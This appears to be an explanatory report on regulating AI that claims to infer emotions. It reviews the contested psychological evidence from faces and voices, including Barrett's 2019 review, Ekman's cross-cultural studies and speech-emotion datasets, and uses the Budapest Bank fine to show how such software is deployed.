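# Regulating AI that claims to read emotions while the science is disputed

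## What does it mean for a machine to infer an emotion?

Emotion inference means drawing a conclusion about what a person feels from signals such as the face, voice, posture or heart rate. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing. Engineers have tried since the 1990s to make computers do it too, in a field called affective computing, and companies now sell the software to banks, employers, schools and carmakers. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines an "emotion recognition system" as AI that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric data is personal data that comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Lawmakers have had to write rules for these systems while psychologists still dispute how much such signals reveal about what a person feels.

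Budapest Bank used software to infer the emotions of people who called its customer service line. *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a case summary on the European Data Protection Board's website, describes the process. The bank recorded every call. Each night the software analyzed the new recordings, picked out keywords and guessed each caller's emotional state, then produced a list of customers ranked by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Staff used the list to decide whom to call back and ask what was wrong. *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*, a note by the law firm CMS, adds that the bank also used the results to rate the employees who had taken the calls. Nobody told the callers about any of this, and in February 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority fined the bank about €650,000.

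### Four claims behind one label

Suppose a woman calls about a charge on her card and the software labels her angry. The label could mean that her voice got louder. It could mean that people who heard the recording would say she sounds angry, which is a claim about perceived emotion, the emotion that observers attribute to a person. It could mean that she feels angry, which is a claim about felt emotion. Or it could mean that she will act on her anger, for example by filing a complaint or closing her account.

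Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next. A sound meter can show whether the voice got louder, but people also raise their voices on a bad phone line, in a noisy street or because they are hard of hearing.

A researcher can find out whether listeners would call a recording angry by playing it to some and counting their answers. The count measures what listeners perceive, and all of them could be wrong about a caller who is in fact frightened of missing her rent. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett makes the same point in *Context Reconsidered* with a close-up of a woman's face. The full photograph shows Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open, and the same facial muscles take on a different emotional meaning when the setting is visible. Much of the research on faces measures only perceived emotion. *Faking It Isn't Making It*, a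 2025 critique of the photographs that researchers commonly use, points out that most show people posing. Nobody can check viewers' answers against an emotion the poser felt, so the main evidence that a picture shows anger is that viewers agree it does.

Felt emotion is harder to check than either loudness or perceived emotion. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review of the evidence on faces, found no objective measure, in the body or the brain, that reliably tells one emotion from another. In anger, for example, blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore mostly ask people what they feel, but people may be unaware of an emotion or lack the words for it. Some researchers rely on observers instead, or assume, for example, that a snake causes fear. The "accuracy" a study reports is therefore agreement between one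 human judgement and another. This is a problem for critics of the technology too, since a weak link between faces and self-reports could partly reflect faults in the self-reports.

The bank can find out whether the caller will act more easily than it can find out what the caller feels, because it only has to wait and see who complains or leaves. It could discover that loud callers close their accounts more often, and use that fact without learning what any of them felt.

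### The measurement terms

Barrett and colleagues set four tests that a facial configuration (a pattern of facial muscle movements, such as a scowl) must pass before anyone may treat it as the expression of an emotion. The same tests apply to a tone of voice.

In this debate, reliability means how often the signal appears when the emotion is present. If 30 of 100 angry people scowl, the scowl has a reliability of 30%. A statistician would call this sensitivity. Elsewhere in psychology, reliability usually means that a test gives the same result when repeated. Barrett and colleagues adopt a convention that counts 70% to 90% as strong evidence for a link between a face and an emotion, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

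Specificity is how often the signal is absent when the emotion is absent. If 100 people are not angry but 20 of them scowl because they are reading small print or have the sun in their eyes, the specificity is 80%.

A finding is generalisable if it holds across people, cultures and situations. *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor*, a 2026 pilot study, had healthy volunteers pose expressions to test a program that might be used in clinics. According to the paper, the result may overstate how well the program would do with patients, who may hide pain or anxiety.

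Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. A program that scored loudness and labeled the score "anger" would give repeatable numbers, but they would be measurements of loudness. According to Barrett and colleagues, studies of faces almost never address validity, largely because it is hard to check what anyone feels.

Reliability can be written as a conditional probability, P(scowl | anger), where the bar means "given": the probability of a scowl, given that the person is angry. Someone who uses the software has the opposite problem. They can see the scowl and want to know about the anger, so they need P(anger | scowl). Barrett and colleagues call this a reverse inference. The two quantities are connected by Bayes' rule:

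P(anger | scowl) = P(scowl | anger) × P(anger) ÷ P(scowl)

P(anger) is the base rate, the share of people who are angry. P(scowl) is the share who scowl for any reason, so it depends on specificity. Suppose a camera at a bank counter watches 1,000 customers. One realistic figure for reliability is 22%, the average across six emotions in a pooled analysis cited in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*. The other figures here are invented.

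| Angry customers per 1,000 | Reliability | Specificity | Customers who scowl | Share of scowlers who are angry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 22% | 95% | 67 | 33% |
| 100 | 90% | 95% | 135 | 67% |
| 20 | 90% | 95% | 67 | 27% |

At a realistic level of reliability, two out of three scowling customers are not angry. Raising reliability to 90% helps a lot, but the gain disappears if anger is rarer, because calm customers who scowl then outnumber angry customers who scowl. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its product detects 90% of angry people even if most of the people it flags are not angry.

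On follow-up calls, Budapest Bank's staff could hear whether customers were really upset, which would have given the bank a useful, if rough, estimate of how often the software was right about the customers they rang. The bank could not learn from these calls how many angry customers the software had ranked too low for anyone to ring.

### What the rival theories predict about faces

How high these numbers should be depends on what an emotion is, and psychologists have several incompatible answers.

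Basic emotion theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman did most to establish, holds that anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and probably a few others are separate states that evolved to deal with recurring tasks of life, each with its own universal signal. In *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, Ekman (1992) described anger as a family of more than 60 expressions that share lowered, drawn-together brows, a raised upper eyelid and tightened lips. The rest varies with the occasion and with whether the person is controlling or faking the anger. The theory predicts that angry people will usually show these core features and that others seldom will, except where "display rules", learned norms about who may show what to whom, interfere. Ekman also expected each emotion to have its own sound in the voice, though he had no cross-cultural evidence for it yet. He left subjective experience off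 his list of the characteristics of basic emotions because researchers knew too little about how feelings relate to the other characteristics. His successors have loosened the scheme. Keltner and Monroy (2026), in *The expression of awe*, look for a coordinated pattern of mouth, gaze, voice and head position, and say only that it has some degree of universality.

Barrett's theory of constructed emotion is meant to explain this variety. On this view, "anger" names a category of differing instances, and the brain constructs each one from past experience and the person's goals in that situation. Someone may scowl in anger at a referee and smile in anger at a boss, and neither face is a truer expression of anger than the other. The theory predicts that any one facial configuration will have low reliability and low specificity across people and cultures. It does allow regularities within a particular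 situation, so a machine might learn how one person tends to look when angry at work, which is a much narrower task than detecting anger in general.

Appraisal theories start from how a person evaluates what is happening: whether it is new, whether it helps or blocks a goal, and whether they can cope with it. In Klaus Scherer's component process model, these evaluations happen in sequence and drive facial movements one after another. A lowered brow might then reflect the judgement that a goal is blocked, whether or not the person ends up angry. Different sequences can lead to the same emotion, so the model predicts more varied expressions than Ekman's theory does, but the movements should still follow the order of the evaluations. Experiments have so far explored little of this variation.

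Social-signalling accounts do not assume that faces express inner states. Alan Fridlund borrowed the idea from research on animal communication. In his summary, *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later*, a display serves the displayer's intentions towards others at that moment. Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023), in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, interpret a scowl as pressure on the other person to submit and a pout as a request for help or comfort, whatever the person making the face feels. The account predicts that facial expressions will depend more on the audience than on the emotion. *A radical new theory proposes that facial expressions are not emotional displays* (Young, 2018) describes an early study that fits this prediction, in which ten-pin bowlers smiled when they turned round to their friends and not at the moment of the strike.

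Ekman thought Fridlund had set up a false choice, since a face can signal to others and be part of an emotion at once. He also objected that Fridlund explained away solitary expressions by supposing that the person was imagining company. In *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence* (2018), Crivelli and Fridlund make a similar complaint that basic emotion theorists bring in display rules only when a face fails to match the prediction. Both complaints seem fair, because an imagined audience or an unspoken rule can be used to reconcile a theory with almost any result.

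If Fridlund is right, a scowl should be a better guide to what a person will do next than to what they feel, and that might be enough for a company that cares only about losing customers. But the evidence for this is thin too. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* (2026) finds little research on whether the faces that people label "angry" predict how the person making them will behave.

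Fridlund holds a minority position. Crivelli and Fridlund themselves cite a poll in which 80% of several hundred emotion researchers accepted that certain facial displays are universal expressions of emotion. But researchers can accept this without believing that P(anger | scowl) is high. Keltner and Cordaro, who work in Ekman's tradition, wrote in 2017 that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between a set of facial movements and every experience of an emotion. Much of the current disagreement is about how large and how orderly the variation is.

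### Where people use it

Call centres rank callers and score staff, as Budapest Bank did. In hiring, vendors have offered to rate candidates from video interviews. Classroom systems estimate whether pupils are engaged or frustrated, and in-car cameras monitor drivers for signs of anger or distress. Advertisers record viewers' faces to test commercials. In policing and security, the idea predates the software. Barrett and colleagues note that the FBI and the US Transportation Security Administration trained agents to look for emotions in faces in order to spot terrorists. In health, clinicians use posed faces in autism research and treatment, and developers hope to monitor patients' moods automatically. *Foundation of Affective Computing & Interaction* (Fu, 2025), a textbook for engineers, treats education, medicine, the service industry and security as standard applications.

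These uses do not all depend on the same claim. An advertiser can work with an average over several hundred viewers, where individual errors may partly cancel out. A police officer or recruiter is judging one person and has to be right about that person.

Regulators have to decide whether a company may sell or use a system that attributes feelings to people while scientists disagree about whether the signals it uses carry that information. If they allow it, they must also decide what proof to require. A further question is whether some uses, such as monitoring employees or schoolchildren, would be unacceptable even if the system were accurate.

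## Do facial movements show what a person feels?

Psychologists have studied this question in two ways. In a production study, they try to make people feel an emotion, or find people who already feel one, and record how their faces move. In a perception study, they show people faces and ask what emotion they see. Only production studies bear directly on felt emotion. Perception studies are easier to run, and for decades they supplied most of the evidence that some facial expressions are universal.

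### The 2019 review

The review by Barrett, Ralph Adolphs, Stacy Marsella, Aleix Martinez and Seth Pollak covers both. The five do not belong to one school. Barrett is known for the theory of constructed emotion, Marsella works on computer-generated humans, Martinez works on software that codes faces, and Pollak studies child development. Adolphs, a neuroscientist, set out a different theory in *Author Reply* (2018), treating emotions as hidden states that scientists infer from several measures at once. He also wrote that the field had no consensus view. The five reviewed more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. Barrett and colleagues list some of their own earlier papers among those that showed people posed faces and called the result "recognizing" emotion.

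They tested what they call the common view, that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a facial configuration that appears often enough with the emotion, and rarely enough without it, to diagnose it. They say that this view simplifies Ekman's theory and that their review is not a verdict on the theory itself.

Barrett and colleagues take their cut-offs, including 70% as the bar for strong evidence, from basic emotion researchers, who proposed them for perception studies. They apply the same cut-offs to production studies. Whether 70% is a fair bar there is debatable, but the results for spontaneous faces are so far below it that a somewhat lower bar would not support the common view either. The table shortens their summary, and "unsupported" means a rate under 20%.

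| Who took part, and how | Reliability | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults in industrial societies, spontaneous faces | Weak | Unknown |
| Adults in industrial societies, posed faces | Weak to strong | Unknown |
| Adults in small-scale societies, spontaneous faces | Unknown | Unknown |
| Infants and toddlers | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| People blind from birth | Unsupported to weak | Unsupported |
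| Viewers in industrial societies, choosing from a list | Moderate to strong | Unknown |
| Viewers in industrial societies, using their own words | Weak to moderate | Weak |
| Viewers in small-scale societies, choosing from a list, before 2008 | Moderate to strong | Unknown |
| Viewers in small-scale societies, choosing from a list, after 2008 | Weak to moderate | Unsupported |

### What faces do during an emotion

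Many production studies describe faces with the Facial Action Coding System, which Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. Trained coders watch a recording and note which "action units" appear. Each unit is a visible movement of one muscle or a group of muscles. For example, unit 4 is a lowered brow and unit 12 is a pull at the corners of the lips. The codes don't label emotions, so researchers can compare them with a separate measure of what the person felt, usually the person's own report.

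*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled studies of this sort in three meta-analyses. The first included only studies that used the coding system and looked for the full predicted expression. In these studies, the emotion and the expression occurred together at an average rate of .13, or about one case in eight. The second added partial expressions and other ways of coding, which raised the rate to .23. The third compared the intensity of the reported emotion with that of the predicted expression and found an average correlation of .30. The match was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise, and results varied a good deal between samples. The 22% in the bank-counter example comes from an earlier version of this work, which covered 76 studies and 4,487 people.

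Durán and Fernández-Dols conclude that the six emotions do not reliably occur together with their predicted expressions. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published comment on their paper, draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. It puts the association at up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and above 76% of the pooled effects from earlier meta-analyses in personality and social psychology. The comment also objects that the original paper's main analyses left out studies of "amusement", which could have counted as happiness, and designs that compare the same person at different moments.

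The two papers partly address different questions. A correlation of .30 is respectable evidence that emotions affect faces. But it also means the emotion's intensity accounts for about 9% of the variation in the expression (.30 squared), which is very little help to someone judging a single caller or job candidate.

The objection about exclusions seems to have some merit. *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (2013), a review of laboratory experiments, found that several studies showed a close link between amusement and smiling. The link between smiling and other positive emotions was low to moderate, and people who were surprised or disgusted made the facial expression traditionally associated with those emotions in only a minority of cases. There was very little evidence on sadness, fear or anger, the emotion Budapest Bank was looking for. The best-documented link therefore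 involves amusement, which is not on the usual list of six emotions.

Comparing a person with themselves matters because people differ in how expressive they are. One person may grin at a weak joke while another barely smiles at a very good one. If researchers pool the two, the connection between amusement and smiling looks weak even if each person smiles more when more amused. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, a study of competitive tennis players, avoided this problem by following each player from point to point, which a camera that records a stranger only once cannot do. The correlation between the intensity of feeling and of expression was .58 for positive feeling after won points and .64 for negative feeling after lost points. These are much higher than .30, but the task was also easier because the study separated only positive from negative,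 without trying to tell anger from disappointment, and the score already gives an observer a good idea of which way a player feels.

Studies of winning judo fighters suggest that smiling depends more on social contact than on happiness. The researchers looked for the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the skin at the corners of the eyes, and which many psychologists have taken as a sign of genuine happiness. Barrett and colleagues report that 8 of 55 winners made one in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second. All eight smiles in the first study came while the fighter was interacting with someone, and contact with an audience predicted smiling better than how happy the fighters said they were. These findings roughly fit Fridlund's account.

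The table has "unknown" entries because most production studies never report how often a face appears *without* the emotion, so nobody can calculate specificity from them. This leaves room for a defence of the common view, because an expression with low reliability can still be good evidence of the emotion when it does appear. In the first row of the bank-counter table, 5% of the calm customers scowled, and a third of all the scowlers were angry. If only 1% of the calm customers scowled, 22 of the 31 scowlers would be angry, or 71%. The software would still miss most of the angry customers, but it would usually be right about the ones it flagged.

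### Infants and blind people

In a study that Barrett and colleagues describe, Camras and colleagues (2007) showed 11-month-olds in the United States, China and Japan a growling toy gorilla head to frighten them, or held their arms to anger them. Observers judged from the babies' bodies that they were afraid in the first case and angry in the second, but the babies' faces moved in the same way in both. Display rules, the social norms about which feelings to show, cannot explain this result, because babies cannot mask their feelings to suit the people around them.

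Bennett and colleagues (2002) found something similar in one-year-olds. When an experimenter held their arms, 24% made the face proposed for anger and 54% made the one proposed for surprise. When they saw a masked stranger, 13% made the face proposed for fear and 37% made facial movements associated with joy.

Studies of infants are weak evidence for either side because babies cannot say what they feel. Researchers have to assume that holding a baby's arm makes it angry. If some of the babies were only puzzled, their not scowling is not evidence about how babies express anger. Older children's emotions are easier to infer from the situation. Sears and colleagues (2014) had families filmed at home over four days and picked out moments of likely anger, such as squabbles between siblings or a parent refusing a request. In those moments, the children scowled about 16% of the time and raised their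 voices 42% of the time.

People blind from birth cannot have copied expressions by sight, so studying them offers a different test. Valente and colleagues reviewed 21 such studies in 2018. The 13 published since 1980, which were better designed, suggest that blind and sighted people move their faces in similar ways during an emotion. Basic emotion theorists can fairly take this as a sign that some of this behaviour does not depend on watching others. Barrett and colleagues reply that blind people also learn about faces from conversation, books and direct instruction. They also point out that both groups' faces matched the expressions predicted for each emotion only weakly or not at all. The groups differed more when researchers asked them to pose an emotion. Sighted people came closer to the predicted expressions for negative emotions, which suggests that people learn these expressions at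 least partly by seeing them.

### How actors portray emotions

*Professional actors demonstrate variability* is one of the few studies that tried to measure specificity. The reasoning, as Barrett explains in Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements*, is that if scowls evolved to communicate anger, good actors should scowl when they portray anger and only then.

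Le Mau, Barrett and colleagues used 604 photographs of actors from two books by Howard Schatz. Schatz had given each actor a detailed scenario, such as a biker who leaves a bar just as a Porsche backs into his Harley. The researchers showed the scenarios without the photographs to 839 people, who rated how strongly each one evoked 13 emotions. The researchers used those ratings to classify the emotion portrayed in each photograph. Three experts then coded the actors' faces.

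The researchers scored how well a face matched the predicted configuration by doubling the number of action units the two shared and dividing by the total number of units in both. For example, if the prediction for anger is units 4, 5, 7 and 23, and an actor shows 4, 7, 25 and 26, they share two units and have eight in total, so the score is 2 × 2 ÷ 8 = .5. The researchers called a median of .4 or more moderate reliability. This test is more lenient than requiring the whole expression to appear.

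Fear (.44), happiness (.50) and surprise (.44) passed at the moderate level, and no emotion reached .7. Awe scored .63, but it had only two scenarios and its specificity was weak. The researchers also had an algorithm sort the scenarios without using the 13 categories, to see whether the familiar expressions would still emerge. It found 80 clusters, 34 of them with at least moderately similar faces. Only one of those 34 resembled a predicted expression for a single emotion, fear.

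The study's "specificity" differs slightly from the measure in the bank-counter example. The researchers took all the faces that matched a scowl and found that 48% went with scenarios that evoked some emotion other than anger. The remaining 52% or so went with anger, which gives an estimate of P(anger | scowl). Anger was the assigned emotion for 128 of the 604 scenarios, or 21%, so seeing a scowl raised the chance of anger from about a fifth to about a half. That is a substantial increase, but inferring anger from a scowl would still be wrong about half the time. Anger did better on this measure than any other category.

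The results were worse for strong emotions. Among the 444 most intense scenarios, the average share of false positives rose from 58% to 77%. The researchers think this is because intense scenarios tend to evoke several emotions at once, and their ratings support this. But a defender of basic emotions could use the same explanation, since a man who is both angry and frightened might well make a face that matches neither textbook picture.

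Another reason for caution is that nobody measured what the actors felt. Good actors may also avoid the obvious expression, and a photographer making a book has reason to prefer variety. Still photographs also cannot show head movements, which are part of the proposed expressions of pride and shame, so the researchers had to estimate the scores for those emotions by simulation. Le Mau and colleagues call for studies with moving images and more cultures.

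The study also tested how context affects the way people read faces. One group of viewers rated the faces alone, and another rated each face together with its scenario. Ratings of the face and scenario together matched ratings of the scenario alone (average correlation .74) more closely than ratings of the face alone (.56), so viewers relied on both, but more on the scenario. The scenario had the larger effect for every emotion except anger.

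### Ekman's evidence from viewers

Ekman's best-known evidence comes from people who had little contact with the West. If viewers agree about faces only because they have seen the same films and magazines, people who have seen neither should not agree. Ekman and Friesen (1971) tested this among the Fore of Papua New Guinea. They told 189 adults and 130 children short stories about emotional events and asked them to pick the photograph that fitted each story. Barrett and colleagues, who criticize this work, still rate its support for the common view as strong.

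Ekman also ran the test in reverse. He asked Fore people to show the face they would make if they were the person in a story, then played videotapes of nine of them to 34 American students, who chose from six emotion words. The students picked the intended word for 73% of the happy poses, 68% of the sad, 51% of the angry and 46% of the disgusted ones, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. They did worse on surprise (27%) and fear (18%). Nine people is a small sample, but the students had never met anyone like them and still identified four of the six expressions far more often than chance.

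Later work extended the finding to much of the world. A meta-analysis by Elfenbein and Ambady (2002) combined 87 studies with more than 22,000 participants from over 20 cultures. Depending on the emotion, viewers chose the expected label for 72% to 93% of faces from their own culture and 58% to 88% of faces from other cultures.

The main objection is to the method. In 83 of the 87 studies, viewers chose from a short list of words. Someone who has no word for a scowling face may still pick "angry" because it is the only unpleasant, energetic option left. Viewers can also learn the intended pairings because the same faces and words recur. When experimenters supplied stories about other states, people readily matched scowling faces with being determined or puzzled. Barrett and colleagues report that Hoemann and colleagues (2018) even got the expected kind of agreement for invented emotions paired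 with invented expressions.

Agreement falls when viewers use their own words. Srinivasan and Martinez (2018) asked speakers of six languages to label facial configurations this way. For the faces closest to the six textbook expressions, between 25% and 49% of the answers were the expected word or a synonym. That is below the threshold for strong evidence. But comparing it with the 70% or 90% in older studies is a little unfair, because people who can use any word are far less likely to give the expected one by chance.

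Ekman replied to this criticism in 1994, arguing that words capture only part of what a face conveys, that translation can fail, and that researchers have no agreed way to decide which free answers count as correct. Barrett and colleagues respond that the first two problems affect any study that uses emotion words, including his. This seems right, but it means that neither method cleanly measures what viewers see.

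Accounts of the original fieldwork also conflict. Richard Sorenson, who worked with Ekman, wrote that people in some of the same samples labelled the faces freely, while Ekman's papers report that they chose from a list. Ekman later denied using free labelling. Sorenson also wrote that when people said something like "she is just looking", the researchers asked them for an emotion word instead.

Newer studies in small-scale societies have been less favourable to Ekman. Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania chose the expected face for a story more often than chance only when the faces on offer differed in how pleasant they looked. Of 27 Hadza with little outside contact, 12 reliably matched the wide-eyed, gasping face to a story about fear. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea tend to see that face as a threat to attack. Himba and Hadza viewers often describe what a face is doing, such as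 looking, rather than a feeling.

Barrett and colleagues grade these studies more strictly than it may appear. They record support as "none" even where viewers beat chance, if the viewers also used the same word for other faces. In four studies by Carlos Crivelli and colleagues, mostly with Trobriand Islanders, viewers consistently linked frowns with sadness at weak to moderate rates, yet all four are graded "none". That is a reasonable way to grade a claim about diagnosis, but it doesn't show that these viewers' readings of faces had nothing in common with those of Western viewers.

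Even if all viewers agreed on which emotion a face showed, the person might not be feeling it. Ekman and others argue that people would not have evolved to see anger in scowls unless scowls went with anger. This argument has some weight, but reacting to scowls can be useful even if most scowling strangers are only squinting, because a person loses little by stepping back from them.

### More than six expressions

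Ekman's successors argue that the debate has focused too much on six emotions and on still faces without bodies or voices. Dacher Keltner and his colleagues now propose more than 20 expressions, which combine the face with the voice, gaze and posture. If they are right, researchers who look only for the six textbook faces will mistake much of what people express for random variation.

Cordaro and colleagues (2018) gave students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States one-line stories about 22 emotions and asked them to pose a response. The researchers found a core pattern for each emotion, along with local variations. Barrett and colleagues count this as moderate to strong evidence of shared beliefs about what anger, fear and surprise look like. But they object that the students were showing what they thought an expression should be, and that poses match the textbook faces more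 closely than spontaneous expressions do.

Even posed expressions do not always match the standard ones. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, participants could produce all the standard expressions when they copied photographs. When they had only a scenario, the target expression came through more clearly than any other only for happiness and surprise. So the participants had the muscle control to make the standard faces, but mostly made different ones without a model to copy.

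The largest study on this side, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021), used online videos instead of posed expressions. A neural network labelled 16 kinds of expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries, and the researchers examined which expressions appeared in which contexts, such as weddings or sporting competitions. Each expression had its own pattern of contexts, and these patterns were 70% the same across 12 regions of the world.

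This figure measures how similar the regions are to one another and is unrelated to the 70% bar in the 2019 review. It does not measure how often people at a wedding make a particular face, or how often someone who makes it feels joy. The link between faces and situations could be equally weak in every region and still produce a high figure.

Critics also object to the labels. The network learned them from human raters, so "triumph" in this study means a face that raters would call triumphant. Nobody knows what the people in the videos felt. The raters all came from India, and their ideas about faces went into every label. One reply is that the network applied the same labels everywhere, so even if "triumph" is really relief, one kind of face still appears in similar situations around the world. That defence would fail if the network were picking up the setting along with the face, for example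 by calling any face in a stadium triumphant. To guard against a related problem, the researchers ran a second experiment that identified the context from the text accompanying a video rather than its images. A remaining problem is that people choose what to film and post, and often perform for the camera.

The study is good evidence that facial behaviour follows regular patterns on a large scale, but it does not show which theory is right. Weddings and football matches differ in their audiences as well as in the emotions they cause, so Fridlund would also expect people's facial expressions to differ between them. Barrett's theory also allows for regular patterns within a type of situation.

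Work by the other camp also finds both shared patterns and variety. Srinivasan and Martinez searched 7 million images and found 17 distinct facial configurations that go with happiness, five with anger and only one with disgust. Barrett and colleagues take this as evidence against a single expression for each emotion. Keltner could take it as support for his claim that there are more expressions than the old list allowed. Jack and colleagues (2016) had people in Britain and China label thousands of computer-generated faces and found 62 patterns, which could be reduced to four that the two cultures shared. These four distinguished broad qualities, such as pleasant from unpleasant, better than they distinguished specific emotions, such as anger from disgust.

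### Where the camps agree

Both camps accept that faces carry some information about emotion. *Faking It Isn't Making It* describes general agreement that certain facial displays accompany certain emotions more often than chance, but calls the relationship weak and variable. Barrett and colleagues say that people do not move their faces at random. Both camps also accept that the same face can mean different things in different settings. The blog post *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* argues that Barrett and Ekman are each right to reject the view they attribute to the other, and that they disagree less than they think.

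Basic emotion theorists and Barrett still disagree about why faces vary, and so about what better measurement would find. If each emotion has a core expression, as basic emotion theorists hold, studies that use moving faces and also consider the head and voice should find a closer link between expression and feeling. Such studies would mostly document more variety if Barrett is right that there is no core expression.

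Ekman's side attributes the agreement among viewers to an evolved ability to read facial signals, while Barrett's side attributes it to learned stereotypes that the experiments helped to produce. Studying spontaneous expressions in remote societies would be a better test than using more photographs, but as of 2019 Barrett and colleagues could not find a study that had measured them.

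## Do the voice and the body show it more reliably?

Budapest Bank's software analyzed recorded calls rather than faces, so studies of facial expressions apply to it only indirectly. Voices and bodies are not necessarily more reliable than faces, though many people expect them to be because it is easier to hold back a scowl than to steady a shaking voice or slow a racing heart. A signal can be hard to fake and still be weak evidence of which emotion a person has.

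### What a voice carries apart from words

Prosody is how someone says a sentence, apart from the words in it. It includes pitch, loudness, tempo and timbre, the quality that makes a voice breathy or harsh. People tend to speak higher, louder and faster when they are worked up, a state psychologists call arousal. Rage, panic and delight all involve it. Valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, has no such clear sign. A furious caller and a thrilled one can both be loud and quick, so a listener has to tell them apart by subtler features such as timbre. Voice researchers commonly find that arousal is easier to hear than the kind of emotion.

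The mistakes of a simple statistical model fit this. In *Modelling individual and cross-cultural variation in the mapping of emotions to speech*, van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri gathered 3,252 minutes of speech from 432 people who were trying to express one of six emotions or a neutral tone. They reduced each recording to seven acoustic measurements and used the model to predict the emotion from them. When the model applied the same rules to every speaker, it often mistook happiness for anger and neutral speech for sadness, as would a listener who could tell agitated voices from quiet ones but little else.

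Human listeners can hear more than arousal in a voice. Scherer and colleagues played German actors' portrayals of anger, fear, joy, sadness and a neutral voice to people in nine countries, who identified 66% of them correctly. A listener who heard arousal perfectly and nothing else could separate anger, fear and joy from sadness and neutral speech, but would have to guess within each group. She would get a third of the first group right and half of the second, or 40% overall if each category had the same number of clips. The real listeners did much better, so these actors' voices also carried some information about the kind of emotion.

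### Listeners from other cultures

*Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (Laukka and Elfenbein, 2021) pooled 37 studies of speech and wordless sounds, with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners identified a wide range of positive and negative emotions in foreign voices more often than they would have by guessing. They did better with speakers from their own culture, and this advantage grew with the cultural distance between speakers and listeners. In *Recognition of emotions in German laughter across cultures*, for example, listeners in Poland and the UK were on average 6% more accurate about German laughs than listeners in India and Hong Kong.

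Doing better than chance is a low standard for a product. In *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis*, Canadian and Chinese listeners identified the emotion in about 60% of posed utterances, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. This figure and Scherer's 66% both count as moderate under the convention that Barrett and colleagues adopt. Both are also near the bottom of the range that older studies found for posed faces from other cultures.

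People seem to differ a lot in how they sound when angry, which makes it harder for software to rate strangers. When van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri tested their model on speakers it had not heard before, it got an average of 22.7% right across the seven categories, where guessing would give 14.3%. Other software might do better, because this model used only seven measurements and the researchers built it to study variation. They found that the link between sound and emotion was fairly steady within any one collection of recordings but varied between collections far more than sampling error could explain.

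A version of the model that also learned the habits of each culture, sex and speaker got 69.8% right, against 40.8% for the version with the same rules for everyone. Both scores are inflated because the researchers tested the model on the same recordings they had used to fit it. The rules common to all speakers contributed only 20% to 25% of the fuller model's prediction, and for most emotions the individual speaker mattered most. A system fitted to one person's voice might therefore do much better than one analysing a new customer's voice.

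### From actors to ordinary speech

Most of these figures come from people who were expressing an emotion on purpose. The psychologist Patrik Juslin asked in a project description whether the voice conveys specific emotions in real life, or only when an actor portrays them in a conventional way. In *The Mirror to Our Soul?* (2017), Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger compared posed and spontaneous speech in three experiments, using 1,877 clips from 23 datasets. Listeners generally rated the spontaneous clips as more genuinely emotional, so the two kinds of speech do not sound alike.

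Juslin's group has since concluded that spontaneous voices from everyday life convey discrete emotions to listeners, according to Uppsala University's *New article by Patrik Juslin et. al. in Emotion* (2020). This counters the view that only actors' voices convey emotion, but the finding concerns the emotions listeners perceive, which may not be the ones speakers feel.

Accuracy may well be lower on an ordinary phone call. The Canadian and Chinese listeners did better when the speaker portrayed the emotion more intensely, and most callers with a billing query are not intensely angry. *Cross-cultural decoding of positive and negative non-linguistic emotion vocalizations* adds that acted sounds may be more typical of an emotion than natural ones. Like most viewers in the face studies, its listeners also chose from a list, which can inflate scores.

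It is hard to say how much lower the accuracy would be, partly because acted and spontaneous speech are not clearly separated. Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri point out that supposedly spontaneous collections also rely heavily on actors. They also argue against blaming everything on acting, because if actors were only reproducing stereotypes that everyone shares, the collections should have resembled one another more than they did.

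### What speech researchers test on

Wong, Talat and colleagues (2026), in *Unrequited Emotions*, checked whether research on speech emotion recognition suits the uses researchers propose for it. They found 7,486 papers in the Semantic Scholar index and kept the 959 from popular speech, language and machine-learning venues. They randomly sampled 108 of these, spread across years and venues, and removed 20 that were mainly about something else. They read the remaining 88 and recorded each paper's stated purpose, emotions covered and datasets used.

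The most common purpose was to make voice assistants and similar systems respond more naturally. Others included healthcare, emergency and customer service calls, and education. Most of the papers (64%) used at least one of the same six datasets, and 35% used no others. None of the six was built for voice assistants, and four consist of acted speech. The most popular, IEMOCAP, contains scripted and improvised scenes by actors, and 41% of the papers used it.

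The mismatch was worst in healthcare. Sixteen papers cited healthcare, usually mental health, as a motive, and 11 of them tested their systems on speech that was almost entirely acted. A program that recognises an actor's sadness may miss depression in a patient who is trying to sound fine.

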